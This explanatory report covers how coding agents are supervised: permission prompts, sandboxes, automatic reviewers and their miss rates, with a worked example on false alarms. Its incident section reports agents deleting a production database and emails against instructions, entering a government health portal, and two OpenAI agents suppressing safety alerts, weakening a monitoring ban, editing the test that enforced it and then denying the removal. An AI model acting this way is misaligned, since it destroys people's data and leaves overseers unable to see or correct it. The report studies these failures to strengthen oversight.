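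The risk of a command depends on its arguments as much as on where it runs. For example, `kubectl get` lists what is running on a cluster of machines, while `kubectl delete` removes it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of a rule that allows `kubectl` without approval only if the next word is `get`, `describe` or `logs`. A person who approves a command without reading its arguments risks serious damage. *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a blog post by the consultancy Develeap, describes a developer who approved a cleanup command for an old project. One of its arguments was `~/`, the home directory, so the command deleted the developer's personal files.

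Using `git push` to upload a company's code to its private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak. Claude Code's automatic reviewer therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It also checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

A permission rule can be much broader than it looks. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with `python` allows almost anything, because `python` runs whatever program it is given.

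### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure in Anthropic's earlier articles was 93%. An approval rate alone can't establish the company's conclusion that many users click through without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions if one in 500 were harmful.

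Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but most reasons to reject a plan have nothing to do with danger.

Settings files are better evidence that people find the prompts tiresome. In June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had rules that allowed interpreters such as `python` to run anything, and another 5% allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar `python` rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. One person's settings let Codex start a second, unrestricted copy of itself without approval.

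People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn here lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

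Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the start. Interruptions are also a weak measure of safety oversight, because none of the five main reasons for them was explicitly about preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

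Sandboxes reduce permission prompts far more reliably than they change people's habits. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the prompts by 84%. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic also tested directly how well people review commands. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

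The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, because every command in the comparison was dangerous. But it probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and knew they were being evaluated. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

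### Automatic reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, replaces most permission prompts with review by a model. Reading and searching need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect through version control. The model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and the use of outside services.

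The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, the second considers the same information more carefully and can still allow the action.

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer that a bad action is fine, and the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. Including them made the reviewer worse in Anthropic's tests. But removing them hides useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it.

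OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job when Codex needs to act outside its sandbox. A separate agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. In the example from Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of 720 actions and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to wait for the user after the other three. People therefore had to respond about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

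In both harnesses, the agent receives a reason for each denial and can try something else. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, so an agent can't keep trying indefinitely.

The reviewers' error rates vary widely with the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic improved the reviewer in response. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports less favourable results from an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests.

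| Reviewer | Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| Claude Code | 128 ambiguous requests about infrastructure | 81% |
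| Codex | synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex | synthetic attacks with planted instructions | 0.7% |

These tests used different versions of auto mode and different cases, so the figures can't be averaged into a single miss rate. The cases in the first row are the most realistic, but there are only 52 of them, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Most of the synthetic cases were probably easier to recognise, and the ambiguous requests were designed to be hard.

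In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Auto-review on 72 attacks that planted instructions in material the agent read, with ten attempts each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the models. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, but only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so there was almost nothing left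 for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Auto mode also looked safer in Anthropic's data from real use. Anthropic's safety software flagged some sessions for review in May and June 2026, and a model then graded them. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates cover only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have done so because their work was riskier.

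### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 500 is harmful, and a reviewer flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) Over 50,000 actions, the result is:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 2,495 | 2,575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 47,405 | 47,425 |
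| Total | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,575 flags, about 3%, are real. In general, let h be the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of harmful actions that the reviewer flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags. The share of flags that are real is

h·r / (h·r + (1 − h)·f).

Because harmful actions are rare, flagging fewer ordinary actions usually raises the share of flags that are real much more than catching more harmful ones does. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the first of its two stages alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. If one action in 500 were harmful, about 2% of its flags would be real. Adding the second stage lowers the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% and raises the share of harmful actions missed to 17%. At the same rate of harmful actions, 29% of flags would then be real.

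Harmful actions may be much rarer than one in 500. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of OpenAI's internal coding runs. Deliberate tests caused many of those alerts. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, only 2% of the actions flagged by auto mode's full reviewer would be harmful.

False alarms matter less if the agent can try another approach. Sending every flag to a person brings back the problem of people approving harmful actions. In the invented example, if people rejected flagged actions no more reliably than Anthropic's testers did, they would stop only about 11 of the 100 harmful actions. People who knew that a reviewer had already flagged an action would probably be more careful, but they would still see about 31 false alarms for each real one.

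### Four incidents

In July 2025, a programming agent on the platform Replit deleted the production database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze changes, but it could still write to live data. It deleted the database without asking for permission, then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from production ones.

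An agent can also lose an instruction about approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the conversation, which shows that the agent kept going after several messages telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox, but according to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction from its context.

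That is Yue's diagnosis, and it may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that instructions to "be proactive" may have remained in the agent's files, despite an attempt to delete them all. Either way, the harness let the agent delete email without approval, with only an instruction in the conversation to prevent it.

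The breach of an Australian government health portal affected people who weren't using an agent. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task entered the Medicare statistics portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

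The agent's harness evidently let it reach outside systems and kept enough of a record for OpenAI to reconstruct the breach later, but nobody acted on that record at the time, so it couldn't prevent harm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing past runs after a separate incident. OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

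In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). A researcher asked the first agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, to build test tasks from feedback in a Slack channel without posting any messages there. The agent and its sub-agent at first agreed that this instruction didn't apply to safety alerts, but the agent later had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

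The second agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, was migrating a program by following a reference version. It had been told never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the work to another agent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents treated the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also changed the test that had guaranteed monitoring. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it hadn't.

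OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, yet neither run stopped automatically. One possible reason is that Auto-review examines only actions that need approval, so it doesn't check edits inside the sandbox. OpenAI has now given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring and plans to stop any workload that can't show it is adequately monitored. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company considers "benign" over-persistence a possible cause but has no satisfying explanation.

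The second case shows a risk that Anthropic had anticipated in auto mode. A sub-agent receives its instructions from another agent, so a reviewer that looks only at the sub-agent's work may mistake those instructions for the user's. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, and reviews the sub-agent's actions again before the sub-agent returns its result. The first review might catch a weakened instruction if the reviewer can see the original.

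### What incident reports can't show

An incident report can show that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens also requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Four incidents in 1,000 runs would be much more alarming than four in a billion.

Public incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone has to notice the damage, connect it to an agent and decide to publish. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another incident led it to search its old runs, and a company that never searches will have fewer incidents to report. Yue's deleted email became widely known partly because Yue works on AI safety. Cases where a gate worked are rarely reported, although Anthropic has published three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an agent's attempt to shut down about 2,000 running workloads.

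Alert counts can be divided by the number of runs to give a rate, but they are incomplete. The 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of OpenAI runs don't include anything the monitor missed, and an agent that suppresses its alerts lowers the count. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra was also the model that removed a monitor in October. The lower flag count doesn't rule out such incidents, because some flags remained and a model may behave better when a task looks simulated.

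### The case for more gates and the case for fewer

The best reason to keep requiring human approval is that some actions can't be undone. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, recommends human approval for consequential actions because monitoring can miss problems. It also explains that OpenAI's monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it.

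People also know things that a reviewing model has to infer. Auto mode's typical mistake is to misjudge what the user agreed to, a question the user could answer immediately. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more broadly that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, so developers can make an agent more capable without giving it more autonomy.

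The argument for fewer approval prompts is that people may approve actions without reading them, whereas a sandbox without network access works as well on the thousandth command as on the first. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* therefore argues for limiting what an agent can reach, with review as a second layer. In one internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, checking it against the user's wishes would not have caught the problem, and only limits on file and network access would have helped.

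Isolation has drawbacks too. An agent that has to deploy a program needs network access and credentials, and each exception makes some harm possible. Anthropic found that data could leave one of its sandboxes through a service that the sandbox had to allow. Strong isolation also prevents a company's own security software from inspecting what happens inside a virtual machine.

These positions are compatible if the gates cover only a few actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface are irreversible, or four in 500. If the one harmful action in 500 is among those four, a person would have to review four actions to find it instead of 500. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification. Reversible actions can also do harm, so a sandbox and an automatic reviewer would still have to handle the rest.

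This compromise depends on people paying attention when prompts are rare. Anthropic's study gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. But the testers had nothing of their own at risk, and the prompts for dangerous commands didn't stand out from the others. A better test would give people a few prompts about systems they are responsible for, with the likely consequences stated in plain language.

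### Approvals as records

Fu and colleagues include human oversight among the open problems for harnesses, and treat safety and accountability as part of the harness's state. On this view, an approval is a stored record that the harness can look up, like a file or a test result. An invented record for the database migration might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | `npm run migrate`, with the exact version of the script |
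| Target | production database |
| Shown to the person | the command, the target and the two tables it would change |
| Decision | allowed once, by the database's owner |
| Expiry | after 30 minutes, or as soon as the script changes |
| Result | two tables changed, with the location of the backup |

Codex can export users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions to a company's security logs. When security software reports something unusual, OpenAI uses an AI system to compare the alert with these logs, and its security team reviews the analysis.

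Such a log helps people work out afterwards what happened. A stored approval can also control what happens next, if the harness checks it before every risky action. Yue's instruction would then have been stored as a rule that deletions need approval, outside the conversation, where compaction couldn't remove it. Astra's sub-agent would have received the original ban on disabling the monitor instead of a weaker paraphrase. An automatic reviewer could also compare an action with the exact scope of an approval, rather than inferring consent from a phrase such as "clean up the PR". Kekatos and colleagues' monitors raised many of their false alarms because they lacked such records.

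As with permission rules, the agent must not be able to write to these records. Each approval must also be worded precisely, because the harness will still apply a vague one. A record can show that a person clicked "allow" but not that they understood the command. If users keep approving 97% of prompts, many of the stored approvals may be for prompts that nobody read. Recording what the person saw and how long they took to decide would at least let an auditor find approvals made in half a second.
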